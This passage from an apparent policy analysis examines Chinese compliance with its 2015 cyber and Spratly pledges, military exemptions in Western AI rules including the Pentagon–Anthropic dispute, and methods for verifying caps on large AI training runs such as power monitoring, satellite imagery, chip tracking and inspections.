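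The condition about intent reflects an American distinction. Segal and Laskai explain in *A New Old Threat* that the United States expects every government to hack for national security, and does so itself, but objects to hacking to benefit companies. So the pledge forbids stealing a satellite design to help a Chinese manufacturer win customers, but not stealing the same design for the PLA. In China, though, the same state-owned group may well build both the commercial and the military satellites.

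Xi's spoken version was broader because it set no condition about the purpose of the theft. He said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. An official who wanted permission to continue such theft would presumably rely on the written text.

The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. China named the police ministry, the MSS, the justice ministry and the internet regulator as participants, but not the PLA, which Americans considered one of the worst offenders. If the Americans had traced a theft to an army unit, the Chinese participants could have done little more than pass on the complaint, because the police and the MSS have no authority inside PLA compounds, as Mattis (2015) noted in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*.

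### Fewer break-ins, but the decline began in 2014

The best public numbers come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye studied 72 groups of hackers that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins to victims' networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organizations.

The monthly number of active Chinese cyberattacks peaked at just over 70 in September 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). It had fallen to about 10 by early September 2015, before Xi and Obama made the pledge, and it stayed below 10 the following spring. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

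The monthly figures count every compromise that was active in a month, so one that lasted ten months counts ten times. Part of the decline could therefore be due to victims removing hackers sooner. FireEye also saw mostly its own customers' networks, and it couldn't count compromises it didn't detect.

Still, the decline was probably real. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also reported less Chinese hacking, and FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline. In August 2016 the company announced that it would lay off about 10 percent of its staff, and its executives blamed the layoffs on the fall in Chinese attacks.

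Thirteen of the groups continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal it. Such software could have military or commercial uses, and FireEye wrote that it could not classify this kind of theft without knowing who used the data.

Other Chinese hackers may have turned to different countries. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

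### The cases against the MSS

From 2017, American prosecutors brought a series of cases about newer thefts. That November they announced charges against three people from Boyusec, a Guangzhou company, for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. Boyusec seems to have been an MSS contractor, according to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*.

A bigger case followed in December 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, two men belonged to a group called APT10 and worked with the MSS's bureau in Tianjin. The group allegedly broke into companies that manage other companies' computers and used that access to enter their customers' networks. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a mining company, a drilling company and a car parts supplier, which are hard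 to explain as military targets. The group also allegedly stole personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy members, but the pledge does not forbid that kind of spying.

American officials differed on whether this broke the pledge. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity "violates the commitment". On the same day, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018) wrote in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* only that the United States was "concerned" that it did. The charges were computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity theft, none of which required prosecutors to show that a Chinese company had benefited.

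Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that the government had "never in any way participated in or supported" the theft of commercial secrets, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). She also accused the United States of large-scale cyber espionage against foreign governments and companies.

Most of these allegations never reach a jury because the defendants stay in China. One exception is the case of Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer from Jiangsu province. In 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. His conviction is much stronger evidence that the MSS wanted trade secrets, but he worked mainly by recruiting engineers, and the pledge covers only theft by computer.

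In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, another alleged contractor, to the United States. He is charged with stealing COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 at the direction of the MSS's Shanghai bureau (U.S. Department of Justice, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*). That research would have been valuable to a vaccine company, but also to any government during a pandemic.

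Analysts disagree about whether China kept the pledge. CNAS found fairly little evidence by April 2018 of hacking that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute later that year concluded that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. The MSS probably did break the pledge, since national security is a poor explanation for hacking a mining company, but the condition about intent makes this very hard to prove in public.

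### Why the break-ins fell

Some people credited the pledge with the drop in Chinese hacking, and in June 2016 Reuters reported that China appeared to be keeping it (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, Fortune, 2016). The pledge may explain why hacking stayed low that year, but it can't explain a decline that began in 2014, before the pledge was made. Segal and Laskai suggest that the hacking may have returned because of American tariffs and investment restrictions. If so, Beijing kept the pledge only while it was getting something in return.

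American pressure fits the dates better. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing trade secrets, and the decline in hacking began within a few months. The threat of sanctions came later, so it helps explain why Xi made the pledge but not why the hacking had already fallen. Obama created the legal power for sanctions in April 2015, and that summer, as reports spread that he was about to use it, Beijing sent a senior Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

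It's less obvious why the indictments would have worked, since China would never hand over the officers. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) suggests that they gave Xi information about corruption in the army, which he was trying to stamp out. Some army hackers seem to have been moonlighting. The indictment alleges that a state-owned company "hired" the PLA's Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence.

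James Lewis, an analyst in Washington, likewise told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption. The army's reorganization is a weaker explanation for the decline in hacking, because Xi moved most of the army's hackers into the new Strategic Support Force at the end of December 2015, when the decline was nearly over. The reorganization may have kept them from hacking companies afterward, because the new force concentrated on preparing for war, according to The Strategist.

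Or the work may have moved to the MSS, whose hackers were better at hiding. In February 2016 the security company CrowdStrike described a "mission shift" from the army to the MSS and the police, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that unnamed American officials attributed much of the shift to the 2014 indictments. The move also had a legal advantage, because an intelligence agency can more easily argue that it is stealing security secrets, as David Sanger of The New York Times noted in an article excerpted by China Digital Times (2016).

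The later indictments support this explanation, but "shift" may be slightly misleading. APT10 had allegedly been hacking since 2006 and had begun its campaign against computer service companies by 2014, so the MSS may have continued its own operations while the PLA cut back. The PLA did not stop completely, however. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four PLA officers with hacking the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and taking trade secrets and the personal data of about 145 million Americans.

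These explanations fit together fairly well. American exposure and Xi's campaign against corruption probably made the army cut back, the pledge made the cutback official, and the MSS carried on more quietly. Counting only the army's break-ins would have made the pledge look like a success. Similarly, if China promised to restrain military AI, the PLA could close a laboratory and the MSS could hire its engineers, and the number of military projects would fall even if the work continued.

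In October 2015 Mattis argued that because the PLA obeys the Party, its hacking should drop dramatically within weeks if Xi was sincere. But by then there was little PLA hacking left to reduce. The case shows that the army will largely give up something profitable when Xi has his own reasons for wanting it to, but it is much weaker evidence that the army will do so because he promised a foreign president.

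### The Spratly Islands

China had been piling sand onto seven reefs in the Spratlys since late 2013, and Obama raised the construction with Xi. At the press conference, Xi said that the work did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". China's official list of the summit's results omits this statement, but Xinhua, the state news agency, reported it in *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), using the Chinese name for the Spratlys. Foreigners took it as a fairly broad assurance. A Reuters report in Stabroek News (2015) described Xi as denying any plan for military strongholds there.

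Xi's actual words committed him to less, because he described an intention, which can change, and did not define "militarization". Satellite pictures already showed a runway about 3,000 meters long on Fiery Cross, one of the reefs.

In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, identified large anti-aircraft guns and probable anti-missile guns in pictures of all seven reefs. By 2017 China had built a long runway and hangars for 24 fighter jets on each of Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief reefs. In May 2018 CNBC reported, citing American intelligence, that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on all three.

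Beijing answered that defensive facilities do not count as militarization. In December 2016 the Defense Ministry called the installations legitimate self-defense and compared them to a slingshot readied when somebody swaggers up to the door. Chinese officials also argued that the American warships sailing past were the ones militarizing the area.

In June 2015, three months before Xi spoke, the Foreign Ministry had said the construction would serve "necessary military defense" as well as civilian needs, so the defensive justification wasn't purely an excuse made up afterward. Other governments with claims in the Spratlys also keep troops there. The argument is reasonably convincing for anti-aircraft guns, which can't hit much beyond their own reef, but much less so for 72 fighter hangars and for missiles that can reportedly sink a ship more than 500 kilometers away.

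Xi almost certainly knew about the bases, because they took years to build and projects that large need his approval. His statement did not restrain the PLA, whether he meant "militarization" narrowly from the start, changed his mind, or misled Obama.

### A runway and a motive

Nobody needed a spy to find the bases. The reefs are in known places, concrete is hard to hide, and a hangar built for fighters looks like one from above. To show that China had broken the cyber pledge, an American official would have had to establish four things:

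1. Somebody broke into a company's network and took its secrets.
2. A particular group of hackers did it.
3. A Chinese government agency directed the group or knowingly supported it.
4. The agency meant to give a company or an industry a commercial advantage.

Security companies can often manage the first two, and an indictment may provide evidence for the third. The last usually requires knowing what happened to the data inside China. Mattis thought checking this would almost certainly mean spying on Chinese companies' networks or communications. Beijing would then have to trust Washington not to pass what it found to their American competitors.

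Yet the satellite pictures did not settle the argument over the Spratlys either, because both governments agreed that the guns were there but disagreed about whether they counted as militarization. A promise to put no missiles or fighter hangars on seven named reefs would have left much less to argue about, though Xi would probably have refused to make it.

Clearer wording would also have restricted the United States. If the cyber pledge had forbidden government hackers to enter any foreign company's network, nobody would have needed to prove a motive, but American spies would have had to stay out too. The human involvement in "major" military operations that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 is similarly vague, and the American armed forces may welcome that as much as the PLA.

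## Military and security exemptions in American and European AI rules

Western governments also exempt their militaries and intelligence agencies from most AI rules. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both exclude military AI. In the United States, the president and the Pentagon govern it through memoranda and directives. On paper, these exemptions look much like China's. The main differences are who makes the rules that apply instead and how much foreigners can find out about them.

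### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organization, so it covers a private arms company as well as an intelligence agency.

The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Recital 24 of the Act adds that international law is the better place for rules about lethal force. The exemption leaves 27 elected governments free to regulate their own armies, though none seems to have passed anything as detailed as the AI Act. China instead leaves regulation of its army to the Central Military Commission (CMC).

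The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use systems. Suppose a company makes software that recognizes vehicles in drone footage.

- If it sells the software only to an army, the Act doesn't apply.
- If it sells the same software to an army and a traffic authority, the Act applies to the product, but the army may still use it as it likes.
- If the army later lends its own version to the police, the Act applies to the police use.
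- If the army buys a civilian product and adapts it for targeting, the targeting falls outside the Act.

A lab that sold one model both as a public chatbot and to an army would be in much the same position in Europe as in China, because its duties would apply to the public product. But the European duties cover more than content. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The army's copy would benefit from this work, although the Act doesn't limit the model's size.

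The Act also covers the police, whereas China's generative AI measures mostly don't cover police bureaus' internal use of AI. For example, the Act restricts live face recognition in public places. It exempts national security but not public security, and the two are hard to separate, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog. A government could call a protest a terrorist threat in order to watch it with otherwise banned software. According to the same analysis, the EU's Court of Justice might narrow the exemption to fit its earlier case law. In 2020 the court held that EU law can apply when a state makes telecoms companies hand over data to its intelligence services.

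### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defense entirely because the organization's founding statute keeps defense out of its work (European Commission, 2025).

A country need not apply the convention to AI that protects its national security, on the understanding that it still respects human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. A lab could therefore train a very capable model and keep it in-house with few duties under the convention.

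Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". This is nearly accurate, since the clause's conditions mostly repeat obligations that countries already have. But the Council's members are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. The court can protect people from surveillance but is unlikely to stop an army from building an AI model.

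### What governs American military AI

The United States has no general AI law from which it could exempt its military. The main public rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined. According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

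A radar-hunting drone that China's UN definition allows would probably need those approvals. Neither country bans building one, but the American rule at least makes particular officials responsible for the decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still allows waivers of some senior reviews and leaves key terms ambiguous.

President Trump ordered an update on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without replacing them.

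The memorandum also "rescinds and replaces" the one that President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to take humans out of actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, wording that the Seoul summit had used a month earlier. Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The ban may survive in military procedures or in the classified annex that the memorandum ordered, but foreigners can no longer cite it. Trump dropped a published limit less than two years after Biden adopted it. Xi Jinping's successor could likewise drop one of Xi's limits, though the American change was public.

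The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain accountable. But its final section prevents anyone from suing the government for breaking it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

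A separate executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in Lawfare. These examinations might warn officials about a dangerous model, but they could also give the armed forces an early look at a useful one. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

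Congress may turn some of the Pentagon's policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the annual defense bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, the system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The committee would also ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Like Xi and Biden's Lima statement, the ban covers the decision but not the advice that leads to it. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would go further and ban AI from nuclear targeting.

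Liang reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) says that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still a committee draft. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The two sides couldn't agree, and in February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum.

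Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down. Trump and Hegseth then accused the company of endangering national security, and the government declared it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar defense contractors from using it in their work for the department.

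The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

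An American company can therefore refuse the military in public, sue it and win part of the case. No Chinese lab is known to have tried. But the refusal did not limit the Pentagon, which can buy from a company that accepts its terms. Under the June memorandum, a company can still decline to sell, but it will find it much harder to sell with conditions. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

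People abroad, including officials in Beijing, could also learn from newspaper coverage of the dispute that the Pentagon would not accept a contract ruling out fully autonomous weapons. That doesn't prove the Pentagon was planning to use Claude in such a weapon.

### The domestic checks compared

| Check | United States | EU countries | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published military rules | A weapons directive and a presidential memorandum with a classified annex | Vary by country | General principles and summaries of regulations, but no known AI code |
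| Legislature and budget | Congress debates a detailed public budget; secret programs have classified annexes | National parliaments vote on defense spending | The legislature approves the defense budget the Party leadership has settled |
| Courts | Can rule against the Pentagon, but often defer to it on security | National courts and the European Court of Human Rights | The Party oversees the courts, and the army has its own |
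| Inspectors | Inspectors general and a weapons testing office | National audit offices and parliamentary committees | The CMC's own discipline inspectors and auditors |
| Press | Publishes leaked documents | Publishes leaked documents | State control, with severe penalties for leaks |
| Companies that refuse | Possible, at a high price | Possible | No known public case |

Published budgets and the press probably matter most to an outsider. Under the Senate committee's text, the Pentagon's testing office would have to check whether autonomous weapons work as intended, and the public 2027 budget request shows that the administration wanted to cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A foreigner could not find the same information about the CMC's Equipment Development Department. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,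 2026) described an internal memo about a new headquarters for drone warfare only days after officials wrote it.

Individual legislators can also question the Pentagon. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's AI steering committee, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A deputy in China's National People's Congress could hardly send such a letter to the Central Military Commission and publish it.

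Inspectors general are weaker than they look from abroad. They can investigate their own departments and publish some of their findings, but they work for the executive branch. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

### Are Western promises more credible?

The case for believing a Western promise is that many people would have to stay quiet to hide a breach. If the United States ratified a cap on training runs and the Pentagon secretly exceeded it, engineers, contractors, budget officials and congressional staff would know. Any of them could go to a reporter or an inspector general, and a newspaper could publish the story without the government's permission. A Chinese engineer who disclosed a similar breach would risk prison or worse, and no Chinese newspaper could publish the story without the government's permission. In the United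 States, a treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who ratifies one has already persuaded some of his opponents.

Skeptics answer that the American system is also good at keeping secrets, despite its official checks. For years the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. A secret court had approved the program and congressional committees knew of it, but the public learned the details only when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013.

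Waivers are another weakness. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that national security bills often include them. He would prefer that Congress vote before the military can use a high-stakes system, rather than let a president waive the limit and report it. In the same article, the analyst Michael Klare said the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

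The checks seem better at revealing a breach than at preventing one, and they work better on large projects than small ones. Somebody would probably leak the existence of a secret data center costing billions of dollars. A change in how much a targeting program does before an officer is consulted might stay secret for years in either the United States or China. American promises are therefore more credible than Chinese ones mainly where they limit the development of very large models.

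Beijing may also worry less about secret American cheating than about a president openly withdrawing from an agreement. The United States has left several arms control agreements this way, and neither its courts nor its press prevented it. Openness gives the other side useful warning of a withdrawal but does not prevent it.

### What a treaty could do with the exemptions

If the two countries agreed to cap training runs at 10^27 operations and copied the wording of the AI Act, the PLA could still train a larger model at a military data center, as long as it used the model only for military purposes. The Pentagon could do the same, and the June memorandum already orders a plan for secure, advanced AI computing facilities. Since the European exemption covers any type of organization, Alibaba or OpenAI could also exceed the cap under an army contract. The word "exclusively" would stop them from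 selling the model to the public, but an army might pay enough to make the contract worthwhile.

Someone who fears losing control of AI should find this treaty especially bad, because it would move the largest training runs to the places outsiders know least about.

Removing the exemption would solve that problem, but each side would have to open programs that it now keeps secret. If American negotiators asked to count the chips at the National University of Defense Technology, they would have to let Chinese inspectors count those at a Pentagon or National Security Agency site. Beijing already objects to rules that its rivals don't accept. Washington might reply that China can learn a good deal about American programs from budgets and newspapers, so equal access for inspectors would leave the United States knowing less about Chinese programs than China knows about American ones. That is a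 fair point, but it is unlikely to persuade a Chinese general to accept more inspections than his American counterpart.

A narrower treaty could cover every large training run, including military ones, but leave each army free to decide how it uses the resulting models. The governments would have to reveal the size and location of their biggest computers, but not their war plans. This would still be a lot to ask of the American and Chinese armed forces, and neither government has proposed it.

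## How outsiders could tell

If the United States and China agreed to cap every large training run, including military ones, each could look for the physical resources the other would need to break the cap. A run of 10^27 operations takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, a building to hold them, as much electricity as a city uses, and staff to keep it all running. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is easier to monitor than data and algorithms because chips are physical objects that can't be copied like files.

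Outsiders would find far less evidence of whether China was keeping a promise to have a human approve every strike. A technician could change a drone's settings in an afternoon to let it strike without approval, and the drone would look the same in overhead images.

### The electricity used by 100,000 hidden chips

A secret PLA cluster as powerful as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 13 months at 30 percent utilization.

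Each H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. The rest of the server brings that to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling and electrical losses add roughly a fifth, making the total about 1.5 kilowatts. The 100,000-chip cluster would therefore need about 150 megawatts (MW) at full load. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 MW. Over a year, 100 MW is about as much electricity as 800,000 people in China use at home.

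China doesn't publish the power use of its bases, so the comparison has to rely mostly on American sites:

| Site | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| Secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100–150 MW |
| US National Security Agency's data center in Utah | 65 MW |
| Tianhe-2 supercomputer, with cooling | 24 MW |
| Average US military installation | 7 MW |

The last figure assumes that about 500 installations together use roughly 30 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The cluster alone would use 14 to 21 times as much as an average American base, so it would be hard to explain at an ordinary barracks. It would stand out less in an industrial zone, where a single aluminum smelter can use several times as much electricity as the cluster.

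Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the site has to release even if the chips are underground. Removing 100 MW of heat with river water that warms by 5°C would take almost five cubic meters of water per second.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a cluster of the same size on the seabed. It would be technically feasible, but so slow and expensive to build that it would make sense only for an operator who cared mainly about concealment. Underwater microphones might find it. Mines and excavated caverns are more likely sites, because technicians can reach the chips and the construction can pass for mining.

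### Satellites and power records

Commercial satellite images have already exposed one large Chinese military program, fields of new missile silos, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. The company that supplied the images says it photographs all the land on Earth every day.

A data center is harder to recognize than a silo, and analysts mostly look for its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a row of cooling towers. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. Thermal images can add evidence that a building is in use by showing the heat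 it gives off.

The secret cluster would be at least ten times the 10 MW limit, so satellites would probably find it if it were above ground and the PLA didn't try to hide it. If the PLA did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders who find a data center may also be unable to tell whether the PLA uses it. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, according to a report described by George Washington University, and the PLA could rent space in any of them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* cites Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centers from public sources, as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

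Beijing Military City, a vast complex under construction near the capital, shows how little outsiders can learn from pictures of a site. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that the complex might hide an AI campus. He found no public evidence of large AI computers there, but adds that China would conceal them. China would do that at any building site, so the argument gives no particular reason to suspect this one.

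Power records would help more, because a data center uses power steadily day and night, while most buildings use less at night. But state companies run China's grid, and a base can generate its own electricity. Without Beijing's cooperation, outsiders could see only the power lines, substations and fuel deliveries.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because several sites can train a model together. The PLA could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw only 5 to 7.5 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably.

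Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines and memory they require, so inspectors at their factories could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data center. In China, the inspections would have to include the factories that make Huawei's chips, since American and Taiwanese records don't cover those chips.

Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The secret cluster would need less than a sixth of the central estimate. Worldwide, Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest.

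### Public documents and intercepts

Outsiders know which commercial models the PLA wants largely because it published its tenders. An army knowingly breaking an agreement would presumably stop publishing tenders, but the sudden silence could itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded they were working on a bomb.

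The behavior of AI researchers might reveal a hidden program in the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An intelligence service could notice if 50 of China's best researchers stopped publishing and moved to Changsha.

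China has made this kind of research harder. In 2023 its main academic database, CNKI, cut foreign subscribers off from parts of its collection, and some Chinese data companies stopped giving foreigners detailed corporate records. That year China also extended its counter-espionage law to documents and data related to national security. The restrictions are far from complete, since American congressional committees still found PLA notices from July 2026. But every published study of such notices gives Beijing another reason to take them down.

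Intercepted communications are the most direct evidence of what Chinese leaders have ordered. They might include an instruction from the Central Military Commission or a contractor's complaint about late deliveries. But the PLA runs its most sensitive systems on isolated networks, and a government that publishes an intercept usually loses the source. So an American president might be certain that China was cheating but unable to convince anyone else.

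### What the Soviet defectors revealed

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how long a state can hide a violation. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon after set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. The military paid for much of its work. Biopreparat's institutes employed tens of thousands of people, and many of the institutes had civilian names and did some real civilian research.

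Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, so R Street's claim that the complying countries didn't notice is too strong. But the US government couldn't prove its suspicions, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

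The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. He described a program much larger than Western governments had imagined. British and American experts visited several of the institutes in 1991, but their hosts still denied the program. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave further details.

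So outsiders waited 17 years for a well-placed witness, even though the program had a huge staff. A secret AI project could get by with a few hundred people, though it would need far more electricity than a biological laboratory. China's AI specialists also need permission to travel abroad, so an insider might never get the chance to defect as Pasechnik did in Paris. China has also been good at catching spies, and reportedly killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

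*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous reporting channels, searches of financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and sting operations that offer researchers illegal work. These could work if the Chinese police used them against a Chinese company, but an American who tried such a sting on a PLA engineer would be spying.

### Inspectors, sensors and the draft treaty

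Inspectors have better tools once they know where a data center is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The paper argues that each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments developed it fully, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The last column applies this scheme to a PLA data center.

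| Layer | What it could reveal | Difficulty at a PLA site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has computed | Each side may suspect the chip's maker of adding a back door |
| Taps on cables between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | A foreign device on a military network |
| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared training | Readings show when the base is busy |
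| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites and false declarations | Telling foreigners is a serious crime |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory accounts | Officers can rehearse their answers |
| National intelligence | Potentially all of these | Strong Chinese counter-intelligence |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers have developed and tested them much further. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of work, but argue that access can often replace technology. For example, if inspectors can walk around and count the chips, the chips don't need to report their own location.

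One favored method, which would not require anyone to read the PLA's code, is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors limited each group of 128 chips to a slow outside connection, the PLA could still use its models but would struggle to train a large one.

Simple power meters also look promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training an operator has hidden among ordinary use of a model. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and it required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. On the secret cluster, a 13-month training run would then take about 25 months.

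None of this finds a data center that China hasn't declared. The most detailed attempt to deal with that is the draft US-China agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Article X has several provisions for finding secret sites:

- Each country may use its national technical means, such as satellites and sensors, and neither may interfere with them or deliberately conceal violations.
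- Countries must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.
- Either country can ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approves it, inspectors get access within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 a year.

The council would start with the United States and China as its only members and would approve inspections by consensus, so China could veto a visit to a PLA base. A veto would look suspicious, but China could defend it as protecting military secrets, and the United States would probably want the same right. The asylum clause is even harder to imagine in practice, because China would have to promise not to punish an officer who told the United States about a secret military project.

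### Protecting military secrets

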